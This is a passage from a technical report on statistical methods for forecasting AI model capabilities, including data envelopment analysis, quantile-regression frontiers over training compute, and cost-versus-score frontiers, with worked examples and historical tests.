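If the other attributes predict an attribute with a given R², the standard error of that attribute's coefficient is 1/√(1 − R²) times as large as it would be without any correlation. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.75 between the log-odds of GPQA Diamond scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. With just these two attributes in the equation, both standard errors would double, and an analyst would need four times as many AI models to offset the increase.

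Suppose attributes x and y are correlated, and two equations fit the data about equally well. The first assigns 10 months to each unit of x and 2 months to each unit of y, and the second assigns 2 months to each unit of x and 10 to each unit of y. A model with one unit of each gets 12 months from both equations, but a specialised model with two units of x and none of y gets 20 months from the first and 4 from the second. Correlated attributes therefore have little effect on the date estimated for a typical model, but they make the estimated trade-offs between attributes unreliable, and those trade-offs are the reason for fitting a surface.

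One remedy is to combine the benchmarks before fitting, as Greer did with satellite properties. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The best predicts the benchmarks' main component from the release date, then predicts each score from that component. This works for forecasting, but a single component, like the ECI, cannot show trade-offs.

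Keeping a few components instead of one preserves more of the variation in the scores. In Zhu's tests with linear methods, three factors predicted scores on a held-out economic benchmark (one that imitates paid work) slightly better than one factor did. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. The scores probably have more than one dimension, but the additional ones are weak.

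The correlations may also be changing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024. Weaker correlations would make the coefficients easier to estimate. They would also suggest that the surface had changed shape, which Alexander and Nelson's method does not allow for. The later group has only four models, though, so the drop may be due to chance.

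### Few models and missing scores

A surface meant to describe the frontier should be fitted to frontier models, and there are few of them. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is based on 13 record-setters. When a regression on n systems uses k attributes unrelated to the date, its R² still averages k / (n − 1). Four irrelevant attributes would therefore explain, on average, a third of the variation among 13 models. With six attributes and 47 engines, as in Alexander and Nelson's study, the figure would be 13%. Greer's rule of thumb for ellipsoids is at least four systems for each attribute, so four attributes would require at least 16 models.

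Adding ordinary models enlarges the sample, but the fitted surface then describes the average again rather than the frontier. Many of the added rows are also the same model with different settings. Several of Zhu's 421 configurations can come from one base model, so they contain less information than 421 separate models would.

Missing scores shrink the sample again, since an ordinary regression can only use models with a value for every attribute. Only 96 of those 421 configurations have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Krakauer looked for the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found only 42% of them. According to Ho and colleagues, some benchmarks share fewer than five models with METR's data, which is too few for a useful regression with the time horizon. The remaining models are not a random sample, because testers choose which models are worth paying to run on a new benchmark.

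An analyst can estimate the missing scores from the available ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests this on new models, using only older models to make the predictions. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12.0 points with one known score, 7.2 with five and 3.7 with ten. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding errors were 7.3, 3.3 and 2.4. Errors of a few points may be acceptable for a rough comparison, but these estimates rely on correlations between benchmarks, so they tend to make an unusual model look typical. If an analyst fits a regression to the estimates as if they were measured scores, the attributes will look more closely related than they are, and the standard errors will be too small.

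### A shape chosen in advance

The analyst has to choose the surface's shape, such as a plane or an ellipsoid, before fitting it. Lim and Anderson (2016), in *Technology Trajectory Mapping Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, object that the trade-off between attributes then comes from the formula rather than from the data. An ellipsoid always implies that each further gain in one attribute requires a larger sacrifice in others, whether or not this is true of the technology.

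Joseph Martino generalized the ellipsoid in 1985 by allowing powers higher than 2. Greer reports that Martino fitted sixth-order surfaces to clipper ships and propeller aircraft. The higher the power, the more the surface resembles a box, on which a system can be near the maximum in every attribute at once. The table gives the distance from the origin for two imaginary systems, with each attribute expressed as a percentage of the highest value the surface allows.

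| Surface | Specialist (100% and 0%) | Balanced system (70% and 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Ellipsoid | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sixth-order surface | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The balanced system is 40% beyond the plane, almost exactly on the ellipsoid and 21% short of the sixth-order surface. Similarly, an AI model that is good at both mathematics and programming could rank well ahead of a specialised rival or well behind it, depending on which surface is used.

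Martino's data also show that progress can change the shape of a surface. His surfaces for older and newer power transistors cross, so the older technology was still better for some combinations of attributes. A single equation that assigns one date to each combination cannot represent this. Fitting a separate surface to each period can, but each fit would have even fewer AI models.

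## Fitting a surface with data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) builds a trade-off surface without a formula for its shape. It joins the best observed systems with flat facets and scores the other systems by their distance from this surface. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced the method in 1978 to compare the efficiency of organisations. Since 2001, forecasters have used a version called technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA) to estimate when a product with given specifications will appear. TFDEA has had some success with fighter aircraft and supercomputers, but the dates it predicts depend strongly on the scale of the scores and on a few of the best products.

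### How DEA scores a system

To find out how far a system k is behind the frontier, DEA looks for the mix of existing systems that beats it by the largest factor on every attribute at once. That factor, φ, is the solution to a linear programme (a problem of maximising a quantity when all the equations and limits are linear):

maximise φ, subject to

- Σⱼ λⱼ yᵣⱼ ≥ φ yᵣₖ for every output r
- Σⱼ λⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ xᵢₖ for every input i
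- Σⱼ λⱼ = 1, with every λⱼ ≥ 0

Outputs are attributes where more is better, such as speed, and inputs are attributes where less is better, such as weight or cost. System j has yᵣⱼ of output r and uses xᵢⱼ of input i, and λⱼ is its share of the mix. The first condition makes the mix at least φ times as good as system k on each output, and the second stops it from using more of any input than system k. Because the shares add up to 1, the programme can't double a small system and compare it with a large one. The programme is output-oriented, meaning that it holds the inputs fixed and calculates how much higher the outputs could be.

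A system with φ = 1 is on the frontier. In a study of flat-panel displays, Lim and Anderson compared a ViewSonic panel from 1998 with the panels available in 2012 and found a φ of 1.78, so some mix of the newer panels was at least 78% better on all eight attributes. If an analyst leaves system k out of the mix, φ can fall below 1. A φ of 0.75 means the other systems reach only 75% of k's performance, so k lies beyond the frontier they form.

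Many studies have no natural input and give every system an input of 1, so any mix meets the second condition. To include an attribute that is better when lower, such as a panel's weight, Lim and Anderson entered its reciprocal as an output. This slightly changes what a mix means. An equal mix of a 2 kg panel and a 6 kg panel weighs 4 kg if weight is an input, but 3 kg if its reciprocal is an output.

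### From a surface to a date

TFDEA repeats this scoring at different dates to see how fast the frontier moves. Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, describe the calculation, which has five steps:

1. Score each system against everything available when it came out. Those with φ = 1 were state of the art.
2. Score those systems again against everything available at the date of the forecast. If φ is now above 1, later systems have surpassed them.
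3. Convert each surpassed system's φ into a yearly rate of change, γₖ = φₖ^(1/(Eₖ − tₖ)). Here tₖ is the system's release date, and Eₖ is the effective date of the mix that beats it, which is the average release date of the systems in the mix, weighted by their shares.
4. Average these rates to get γ.
5. Score the target against the existing systems. If φ is below 1, the target's expected date is E + ln(1/φ) / ln γ, where E is the effective date of the mix in this comparison.

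For example, suppose two AI models come out at the start of 2024. Model A scores 40% on a mathematics test and 20% on a programming test, and model B scores 20% on mathematics and 40% on programming. Model C comes out at the start of 2025 and scores 45% on both.

In 2024, no mix beats A or B, so both are state of the art. A year later, C beats A by a factor of 45/40, or 1.125, in mathematics and 45/20, or 2.25, in programming. The programme returns the smaller factor because the mix has to beat A by a factor of at least φ on both tests. A's rate of change is therefore a factor of 1.125 a year, as are B's rate and the average.

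For a target of 60% in mathematics and 54% in programming, C reaches 75% of the mathematics score and 83% of the programming score, so φ is 0.75. The forecast date is mid-2027, which is ln(1/0.75) / ln 1.125 ≈ 2.4 years after C. A target of 60% in mathematics and 10% in programming would have the same forecast date, because C would still reach only 75% of the mathematics score.

### Which scales suit the method

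TFDEA works with ratios, so every attribute needs a true zero. An analyst can enter time horizons in minutes or hours, because the ratios are the same. Adding a constant changes the results, as it did for Greer's satellites. If every score in the example were 100 points higher, C would beat A by a factor of 145/140, or 1.036, and reach 145/160, or 91%, of the target. The forecast date for the target would then be 2.8 years after C instead of 2.4, even though the models are the same.

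The ECI has this problem because its zero is arbitrary. Suppose the ECI frontier rises from 150 to 164 in one year and the target is 200. At 14 points a year, a straight line gets there in another 2.6 years. TFDEA turns the 14 points into a growth rate of 9.3%, compounds it and gets 2.2 years. Subtracting 100 from every score would give an equally valid scale, but TFDEA would then get 1.8 years. Log-odds are no better, since they are negative for scores below 50%.

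Percentages have a true zero, but they can't exceed 100%. At 12.5% a year, C's 45% would grow to 91% after six years and an impossible 103% after seven. A nearly saturated test distorts the forecast much sooner. Suppose A and B also scored 95% on an old test, C scored 97%, and the target requires 98%. The largest factor by which C beats A on all three tests is now only 97/95, or 1.021. The target is as far away as before, so at this slower rate the forecast date for reaching it is almost 14 years after C.

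The delay arises because TFDEA measures past progress by the attribute on which the old system has fallen behind least, but measures the target by the attribute on which it is furthest ahead. In simple cases like this one, both choices make the forecast later.

Odds, p / (1 − p), suit the method better because they start at zero and have no upper limit. If a score follows a logistic curve towards 100%, its odds grow by a constant factor each year, as TFDEA assumes. Using odds instead of percentages gives a forecast of 3.0 years after C for the target, whether or not the old test is included, and C's 45% would grow to 77% after seven years. Perfect scores are still a problem, as they are with log-odds.

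### The fighter-jet test

Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, compared TFDEA with Joseph Martino's regression, which is similar to Alexander and Nelson's. They imagined an analyst in 1960 who has data on fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1959 and must estimate the dates of seven later ones from their specifications. They used Martino's four attributes: maximum speed, flying hours between failures, payload and the range of the longest-range missiles.

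When Lim and colleagues repeated the analysis, six early aircraft counted towards the rate of change. The F-80 of 1944, for example, has a φ of 1.68 by 1960. The mix of aircraft that beats it has an effective date in early 1957, 13.2 years after the F-80, so its rate is 1.68^(1/13.2), or 1.040 a year. The six rates average 1.069. The mix of older aircraft compared with the F-15 has an effective date of 1956 and reaches only 30% of the F-15's performance. At the average rate, that gap takes 18.0 years to close, so the F-15 was due in 1974. It flew in 1972.

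| Aircraft | First flight | TFDEA forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.0 | 1959.3 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.0 | 1962.6 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.0 | 1976.3 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974.0 | 1967.6 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.8 | 1967.8 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.4 | 1971.8 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.8 | 1975.1 |
| Mean absolute error | | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |

TFDEA's forecast dates were closer to the actual dates than the regression's for every aircraft except the F-5E, whose designers had sacrificed range, an attribute missing from both models. TFDEA's advantage came mostly from its smaller average bias. Its dates were 0.6 years too late on average, while the regression's were 4.9 years too early. The regression was slightly better at telling earlier aircraft from later ones, with a correlation of 0.67 between forecast and actual dates, compared with 0.59 for TFDEA.

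An average error of 3.7 years is also weak evidence that TFDEA forecasts well. Someone who knew only that the seven aircraft would fly between 1960 and 1982 could have guessed 1971 for all of them, with the same average error. The comparison is not quite fair, because TFDEA didn't use the end date, but it shows that we can't conclude much from a test on seven aircraft.

Inman and colleagues report inconsistent p-values. Their text gives 7% for the absolute errors and 13.7% for the squared errors, while their table gives 0.85% and 1.3%. A one-sided paired t-test on the published forecasts gives about 0.9% for the absolute errors, so the table is probably right. But this test assumes that the seven errors are independent, which they may not be, because all seven TFDEA forecasts use the same rate of change.

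The regression table has a more serious problem. Inman and colleagues present it as a fit to 19 aircraft from before 1960, with an R² of 0.943 and a standard error of 3.18 years. Dates between 1944 and 1959 are too close together to produce both figures. The figures match a regression that uses all 19 aircraft in the data, including the seven later ones. The forecasts must come from a different regression, because their squared errors total about 303, more than twice the 141 that the table implies. Presumably Inman and colleagues made the forecasts with the 12 early aircraft alone, which is very few for estimating five coefficients.

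### How much the dating rule matters

Some of the TFDEA forecasts have more than one valid answer, because several mixes can beat a system by exactly the same factor but have different effective dates. For the F-14, the effective date can be 1953 or 1956, which makes the forecast 1977 or 1980. Lim and colleagues got a mean absolute error of 3.7 years by always choosing the earliest effective date and 4.4 years by choosing the latest. Without a rule, the result depended on the software, and three programs gave errors between 3.9 and 4.0 years. They advise researchers to state which rule they use.

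Whether TFDEA uses effective dates matters far more than which ones it uses. The original version dated the whole frontier at the year of the forecast. If we apply that rule to Lim and colleagues' published scores, with 1960 as the date for every mix, the average rate of change falls from 1.069 to 1.043 a year. The method then predicts the F-15 for 1988 and the F-14 for 1998, and its mean error for the seven aircraft is about 16 years. TFDEA beats the regression only with effective dates, so the test is evidence only for that version.

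The test also gave the analyst the real specifications of aircraft that engineers had not yet designed. Nobody in 1960 knew which combinations of speed, payload and missile range later fighters would have. The analyst also knew that all seven designs would eventually fly, so none could prove impossible or be cancelled by its sponsors. An AI forecaster who chooses a target, such as a set of benchmark scores, has neither advantage.

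TFDEA also assumes that the target will be state of the art when it arrives. The F-16 was well beyond the 1960 frontier, but by its first flight in 1974, a mix of newer aircraft beat it by 7.5%. Small, cheap AI models would often violate this assumption too.

### The exascale forecast

*Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development* (Lim, Anderson and Shott, 2014) applied TFDEA to exascale computers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second and did not exist yet. It considered three designs and predicted that either a hybrid or a manycore machine would reach this speed between early 2021 and late 2022. A hybrid machine combines ordinary processors with accelerators such as graphics chips, and a manycore machine uses processors with many simple cores.

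The forecast was correct for publicly confirmed machines. Frontier, a hybrid computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.102 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in the May 2022 edition of TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) describes it as "the first true exascale machine", and the laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022) also calls it the first.

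Frontier may not have been the first exascale system in the world. According to insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022), China by many accounts already had two, and one had been running for more than a year. Neither was submitted for the new list. If those accounts are right, the first exascale system was running by spring 2021, which is near the start of the forecast range or before it.

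This is better evidence than the fighter-jet test in one respect, because Lim, Anderson and Shott published their forecast more than seven years before Frontier appeared on the list. They also allowed for energy efficiency, which can limit the size of a supercomputer. Frontier would need about 21 megawatts to run at its measured speed, given its reported efficiency of 52 billion calculations per second per watt. But this is only one successful forecast, and supercomputers suit TFDEA unusually well. Their speed has a true zero and no fixed maximum, and it had grown steadily for about 20 years. The US Department of Energy also had a programme to build exascale machines, so the date depended partly on government plans.

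### Local rates of change

Forecasting with a single average rate assumes that the frontier moves at the same speed for every kind of system. The six rates in the fighter-jet data range from 1.026 to 1.124 a year. The forecast date for the F-15 is 2002 with the slowest rate and 1966 with the fastest.

Even in the simple example with models A, B and C, the frontier moves at very different rates in different directions. An equal mix of A and B scores 30% on both tests in 2024, and C scores 45% on both in 2025, so the frontier for an all-round model moves by 50% in a year. TFDEA counts only the 12.5% by which C beats A and B on their strongest tests. In the direction of the target, where scores are in the ratio 60 to 54, the frontier moves by 42.5%. At that pace, a model would reach the target 0.8 years after C instead of 2.4.

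Which figure is better depends on what users could already do in 2024. A user could score 30% on both tests by tossing a coin to choose A or B for each question. But a user who sent the mathematics questions to A and the programming questions to B would score 40% on both. C improves on this by 12.5% in every direction, and the target is due after 2.4 years. The faster rate is more relevant for a user who has to choose one model for everything. The question doesn't arise for fighter aircraft, because an air force can't combine the speed of one with the payload of another.

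*Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting* (Lim and Anderson, 2014) estimates a separate rate for each segment of the frontier, which may correspond to a family of products. It tests this on six earlier applications by repeatedly moving the forecast date forward and predicting products released afterwards. Local rates gave more accurate forecasts than a single average, but each local rate depends on fewer products. With six surpassed aircraft, for instance, three segments would have an average of two each.

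Local rates can't help much when the whole frontier moves slowly. Lim and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of commercial airliners, in which the average rate was about 1.002 a year. At that pace, a 1% error in an aircraft's score moves its forecast by more than four years. The forecasts for the four airliners in the test had a mean error of 5.2 to 6.3 years, depending on the rule for effective dates. The Boeing 787-9 had the largest error, with a forecast of 2022 or 2024 against an actual date of 2013.

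One airliner had a rate below 1. The Boeing 777-200ER was state of the art when it came out in 1997. By 2007, a mix of other aircraft beat it by about 1%, but some of them were much older, so the mix had an effective date of late 1995. The time between the two dates was therefore negative, and the formula gave a rate of 0.992, as if the frontier had moved backwards. The earlier study included this rate in its average, which made its forecasts worse.

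### Extreme weights

DEA is equivalent to a scoring model that gives each system its most favourable weights. In the example, the target's weight is all on mathematics, so its programming score hardly matters. This means experts don't have to agree on weights in advance, as they had to for Gordon and Munson's computers, but a system can count as state of the art because of one strength that few users care about.

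*Incorporating Value Judgment in Technology Forecasting Using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Lim and Anderson, 2013) addresses this by limiting the weights, and tests several such limits on liquid-crystal displays. The limits can change a forecast considerably. Suppose each test must have at least a quarter of the total weight. A's best average is then 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20, or 35, so C beats it by a factor of 45/35, or 1.286. C reaches 77% of the target's best average, which is 58.5. The target is now due 1.0 years after C instead of 2.4. Weight limits bring back some of the expert judgement that DEA was supposed to avoid, so an analyst should show the forecast with and without them.

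### Programmes with no solution

The linear programme for a target may have no solution if the target uses less of an input than any existing system. For example, if weight is an input and the target display weighs 1 kg, no mix of displays that all weigh 2 kg or more can satisfy the second condition. Forecasters often care most about these targets, such as a model cheaper than any on the market. Lim (2018), in *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility*, uses a modified programme that gives the usual scores when the original has a solution and still produces scores when it doesn't. He tried it on liquid-crystal displays and got reasonable forecasts for the targets that previously had none.

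Giving every system an input of 1 avoids the problem but not a related one. If all existing models score 0% on a new benchmark and the target requires 5%, the only possible φ is 0, and the formula puts the target infinitely far in the future, however quickly models improve on other tests. The formula can't give a finite date until at least one model scores above zero, and even then the date will be very sensitive to that first score.

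### Sensitivity to one outlier

DEA has no error term, so it treats every measured score as real performance. A single overrated system can therefore distort both the estimated distance to the target and the estimated rate of change. Suppose C's mathematics score in the example should be 45%, but a fault in the test raises it to 50%. A's rate becomes 1.25 instead of 1.125, and the average of A's and B's rates becomes 1.188. C also appears to reach 83% of the target instead of 75%. The forecast date for reaching the target is 1.1 years after C instead of 2.4.

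The newest systems have the most influence, because TFDEA measures every old system's rate against the frontier at the date of the forecast. If one model is the best in every respect at that date, all the rates depend on its scores. A regression line through several record-setters depends less on any one model's scores.

Samsung's 570DX, a 57-inch display from 2007 for indoor and outdoor use, is an outlier in Lim and Anderson's display data. It performed at 151% of the 2012 frontier formed by the other products. If the frontier moved by 10% a year, that would be a lead of more than four years. Part of the lead may come from how Samsung measured contrast. The panel's ratio of 5,000 to 1 is for its dynamic mode, which typically adjusts the backlight to the picture and gives higher figures than an ordinary contrast test.

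A simple check is to leave out each frontier system in turn and repeat the forecast. If leaving one out moves the forecast date by a year or more, the analyst should verify that system's scores before relying on the result. The analyst should not remove it automatically, because a real breakthrough also looks like an outlier at first.

### Use for AI models

No published work appears to apply TFDEA to AI capabilities. The first application was to database systems, but most have been to hardware, including microprocessors, hard disks, battle tanks, electric vehicles and graphics processors. A recent example is *Evaluating and Predicting Technology Development in Smartwatches Using TFDEA* (Ghasemi and Ghiasi, 2025).

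AI models would suit DEA in some ways. Correlated benchmarks make regression coefficients unreliable but do less harm in DEA. If two tests give every model the same score, adding the second changes neither φ nor the forecast. Rapid progress also makes measurement errors less important. If the time horizon doubles every four months, overestimating a model's horizon by 20% is equivalent to about one month of progress, whereas a 1% error for the airliners was equivalent to more than four years.

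The choice of average matters more when growth is rapid, though. If the horizons of two surpassed models imply growth by factors of 4 and 16 a year, the arithmetic mean is 10, or a doubling every 3.6 months, while the geometric mean is 8, or a doubling every four months. For fighter aircraft, the two means are almost identical. The geometric mean suits AI better because it averages growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

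The number of benchmarks is a harder problem. Inman and colleagues note that DEA, like regression, needs many systems relative to the number of attributes. With a dozen benchmarks, few new models would beat an old one on all twelve, so most old models would remain on the frontier and contribute nothing to the estimated rate. An analyst could start with two or three attributes, such as the time horizon and the odds of success on a difficult mathematics test, and check whether adding another changes the forecast.

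## Fitting the frontier at a given compute or price

A record score does not show how much compute or money it took to reach. Developers want to know what score they can reach with a given training budget, and customers want to know what they can get at a given price. Analysts can answer these questions by fitting a curve that lies above nearly all models at each level of compute. They can also look for the models that no other model beats on both cost and score.

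### Quantile regression

Least squares draws a line through the middle of the data because it penalises a point 10 above the line as much as a point 10 below it. Quantile regression uses an unequal penalty, called the pinball loss. If a model's score differs from the line by r, and the analyst wants the quantile τ, the penalty is τ × r for a model above the line and (1 − τ) × |r| for a model below it. For the 98% quantile:

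- A model 10 points above the line adds 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.
- A model 10 points below the line adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

The fitted line is the one with the smallest total penalty. Raising the line by one point lowers the penalty by 0.98 for each model above it and adds 0.02 for each model below it, so the total falls as long as more than 2% of the models are above the line. The best line therefore has about 2% of the models above it.

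### Scores at a given training compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate the scores developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text (pre-training) and then adapt it, for example to follow instructions (post-training). Anyone can adapt an open-weight base model, so a popular one can have hundreds of variants. Each data point pairs a variant's score with the pre-training compute of its base model.

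The scores come from about 5,000 existing models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and about 2,400 more that the researchers tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the 98% quantile as a logistic function of the logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz))), where z = log₁₀(compute)

The curve rises from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L. Because b cannot be negative, more compute never lowers the predicted score. The table gives the estimates for 10²⁴ operations.

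| Benchmark | What it tests | 98% quantile at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

For scale, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and that of GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶.

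Zhang and colleagues considered fitting the highest score in each compute range instead. They decided against it partly because some ranges contain many more models than others, and a range with more models tends to have a higher top score even if its models are no better. Unlike a curve through the highest scores, a quantile also gives a prediction that later data can test, namely that 2% of models will score above it.

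Outliers were another reason. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best variants of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not establish the cause. They note that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, but an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions.

A 98% quantile differs clearly from the maximum only when there are well over 50 models. In the earliest period in the data, ten base models had at least ten variants each, for a total of 436. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B accounted for 299 of these, and the other eight had between 10 and 26 each. At most levels of compute, the curve's position therefore depends heavily on the assumed logistic shape.

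### Errors on later models

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and compared it with the models from the next period. The table gives the average results for the logistic curve and three alternatives.

| Type of boundary | Coverage error | Pinball loss |
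|---|---|---|
| The same score at all levels of compute | 3.6% | 0.00623 |
| A separate constant for each compute range | 2.8% | 0.00500 |
| A more flexible rising curve | 2.4% | 0.00492 |
| Logistic curve | 2.2% | 0.00493 |

The coverage error is the difference between 98% and the share of later models that fall below the boundary, so an error of 2.2% does not mean that predicted scores were wrong by 2.2 points.

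Coverage error hardly penalises a boundary that is too high. A flat line at a score of 100% would have every model below it, so its coverage error would be only 2.0%, lower than the logistic curve's. Pinball loss is more informative because it also rises when the boundary is too far above the models. On pinball loss, the logistic curve beats the constant by 21% and the separate constants by about 1%, but it does not beat the flexible curve. Compute clearly helps to predict attainable scores, but there is little evidence that the relationship is logistic rather than some other rising curve.

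On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points, so at most about 4% of the later models exceeded the boundary. On MATH Level 5, too many models exceeded it, because the attainable score at a given compute kept rising. IFEval had a milder version of the same problem in the earliest comparison.

The frontier can shift over years even when it is stable from one quarter to the next. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the 98% quantile for models with 13 billion parameters rises from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data. The 53.9% for mathematics in the first table is therefore probably much too low for recent models.

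Better post-training may explain why mathematics changed most. Models without post-training already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The compute measure also excludes post-training, so if a developer doubles the compute it uses for reinforcement learning and the model improves, the improvement appears as a higher score at the same measured compute.

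The 2,400 newly tested models include releases up to March 2026. On most tasks, even the best of these models scored below the boundaries from the leaderboard. The exceptions were again in mathematics, mainly at high compute. This is reassuring for someone who wants an upper limit, but about 48 of the 2,400 models should score above a true 98% quantile, so the boundaries were probably somewhat too high for this group.

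The comparisons between periods used only levels of compute that occurred in both the earlier and later data. The results therefore support a statement such as "next quarter's models with 10²⁴ operations will rarely exceed 56% on MMLU-Pro". They don't show what a model with ten times more compute than any in the data would score, which forecasters of the overall frontier usually need to know.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to Epoch AI's smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition, did not. Compute is less useful for predicting the frontier on those two tests.

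An analyst can fit such a curve without testing every model. The researchers selected models spread across the compute range, favouring those that would reduce the curve's uncertainty most for their testing cost. Assuming that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its size, they recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and with 5% for GPQA and MuSR.

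### Separating noise from inefficiency

Stochastic frontier analysis, which Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt introduced in 1977, treats the distance between a system and the frontier as the sum of two parts:

score = f(x) + v − u

Here f(x) is the frontier at compute or price x, v is measurement noise of either sign, and u is inefficiency, which cannot be negative. Unlike DEA, which has no error term, this method allows a model to lie above f(x) by luck.

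The analyst observes only v − u, the noise minus the inefficiency, so separating the two requires assuming a distribution for each. A common choice is a normal distribution for the noise and the positive half of a normal distribution for the inefficiency. Symmetrical noise cannot produce a long tail of models far behind the rest, so the method attributes such a tail to inefficiency. If the models are spread symmetrically around a line, the method attributes all of the spread to noise and puts the frontier on the average line, even if many models are inefficient.

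AI analysts could separate noise from inefficiency more reliably by using the scores' published errors to set the size of the noise. They would still have to interpret the inefficiency. A small model may score far below the frontier because its developer designed it to be cheap, and if x is training compute alone, the method would count that choice as inefficiency.

### The frontier of cost and score

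The simplest price frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both cost and score. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) tested 97 models on multiple-choice questions from Chilean exams for teachers. Six were on the frontier: Llama 3.2 1B, Liquid AI's LFM-7B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. LFM-7B scored 62% at $0.01 per million tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for), Qwen 3 8B scored 74% at $0.035, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 89%.

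Their frontier is a convex hull, which is slightly stricter than the simple definition. Suppose model A scores 50% for $1, B scores 60% for $2 and C scores 80% for $3. No model beats B on both cost and score, but a user who sends half the questions to A and half to C pays $2 on average and scores 65%, so B is inside the hull. This argument requires a linear cost axis, because on a logarithmic one the straight line between two models lies above the scores a user can get by dividing questions between them.

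The best score available at $0.10 per million tokens rose from 50% in April 2024 to 70% in November 2024 and 82% in June 2025. In April 2024, the best model at any price was Claude 3 Opus, which scored 76% and cost $15 per million tokens, so within 14 months customers could get a better score for 1/150 of the price.

These prices cover only input tokens. Lelièvre and colleagues told the models to answer directly, but reasoning models can still produce long hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output. The frontier therefore understates what those models cost to use.

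### The cost of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines cost and accuracy into one number. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the expected cost of a correct answer is C / R. A model that costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $0.20 per correct answer. One that costs $0.15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $0.17, so the model with the higher price per attempt is cheaper per correct answer. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. It also leaves out the cost of checking answers, which adds to the cost of every attempt, including failed ones.

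The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert. Including the expert keeps the figure finite when no model can solve the problem, but the expert's fee can dominate the average across problems. If models solve 90% of problems for $0.10 each and an expert charges $10 for each of the rest, the average is $1.09, of which $1.00 goes to the expert. Cheaper models would hardly change this average, but a model that solved more of the remaining problems would lower it substantially.

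Erol and colleagues compared ten models from May 2024 to February 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, the small Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.000048 per correct answer, and OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much. For problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with an expert available, the average cost was $14.01 with GPT-4o, $2.85 with o1 and $2.03 with o3-mini. Without the reasoning models, the AIME frontier would have been about five times as expensive.

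A further test spent more on each question by generating three or four answers and taking the most common one. This did not lower the frontier cost on any of the six benchmarks. A method can therefore raise the record score without lowering the cost of a correct answer.

They estimate that the frontier cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. These figures come from the curve

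cost = a·e^(−bt) + c

and only the first term halves. If a is $80 and c is $20, the cost falls from $100 to $60 after one halving time, $40 after two and $30 after three, and never goes below $20. A forecaster who halved the whole cost each time would expect $12.50 after three. With three parameters and only ten models, the floor is also hard to estimate.

### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the model's price at the time, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website from April 2024 to November 2025. A reasoning model with a low price per token can therefore count as expensive if it writes long answers. The largest dataset, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models, and the smallest, for SWE-bench Verified, has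 21 prices for 19 models.

They removed every model that an earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, and fitted the equation

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ log-odds(score) + β₂t

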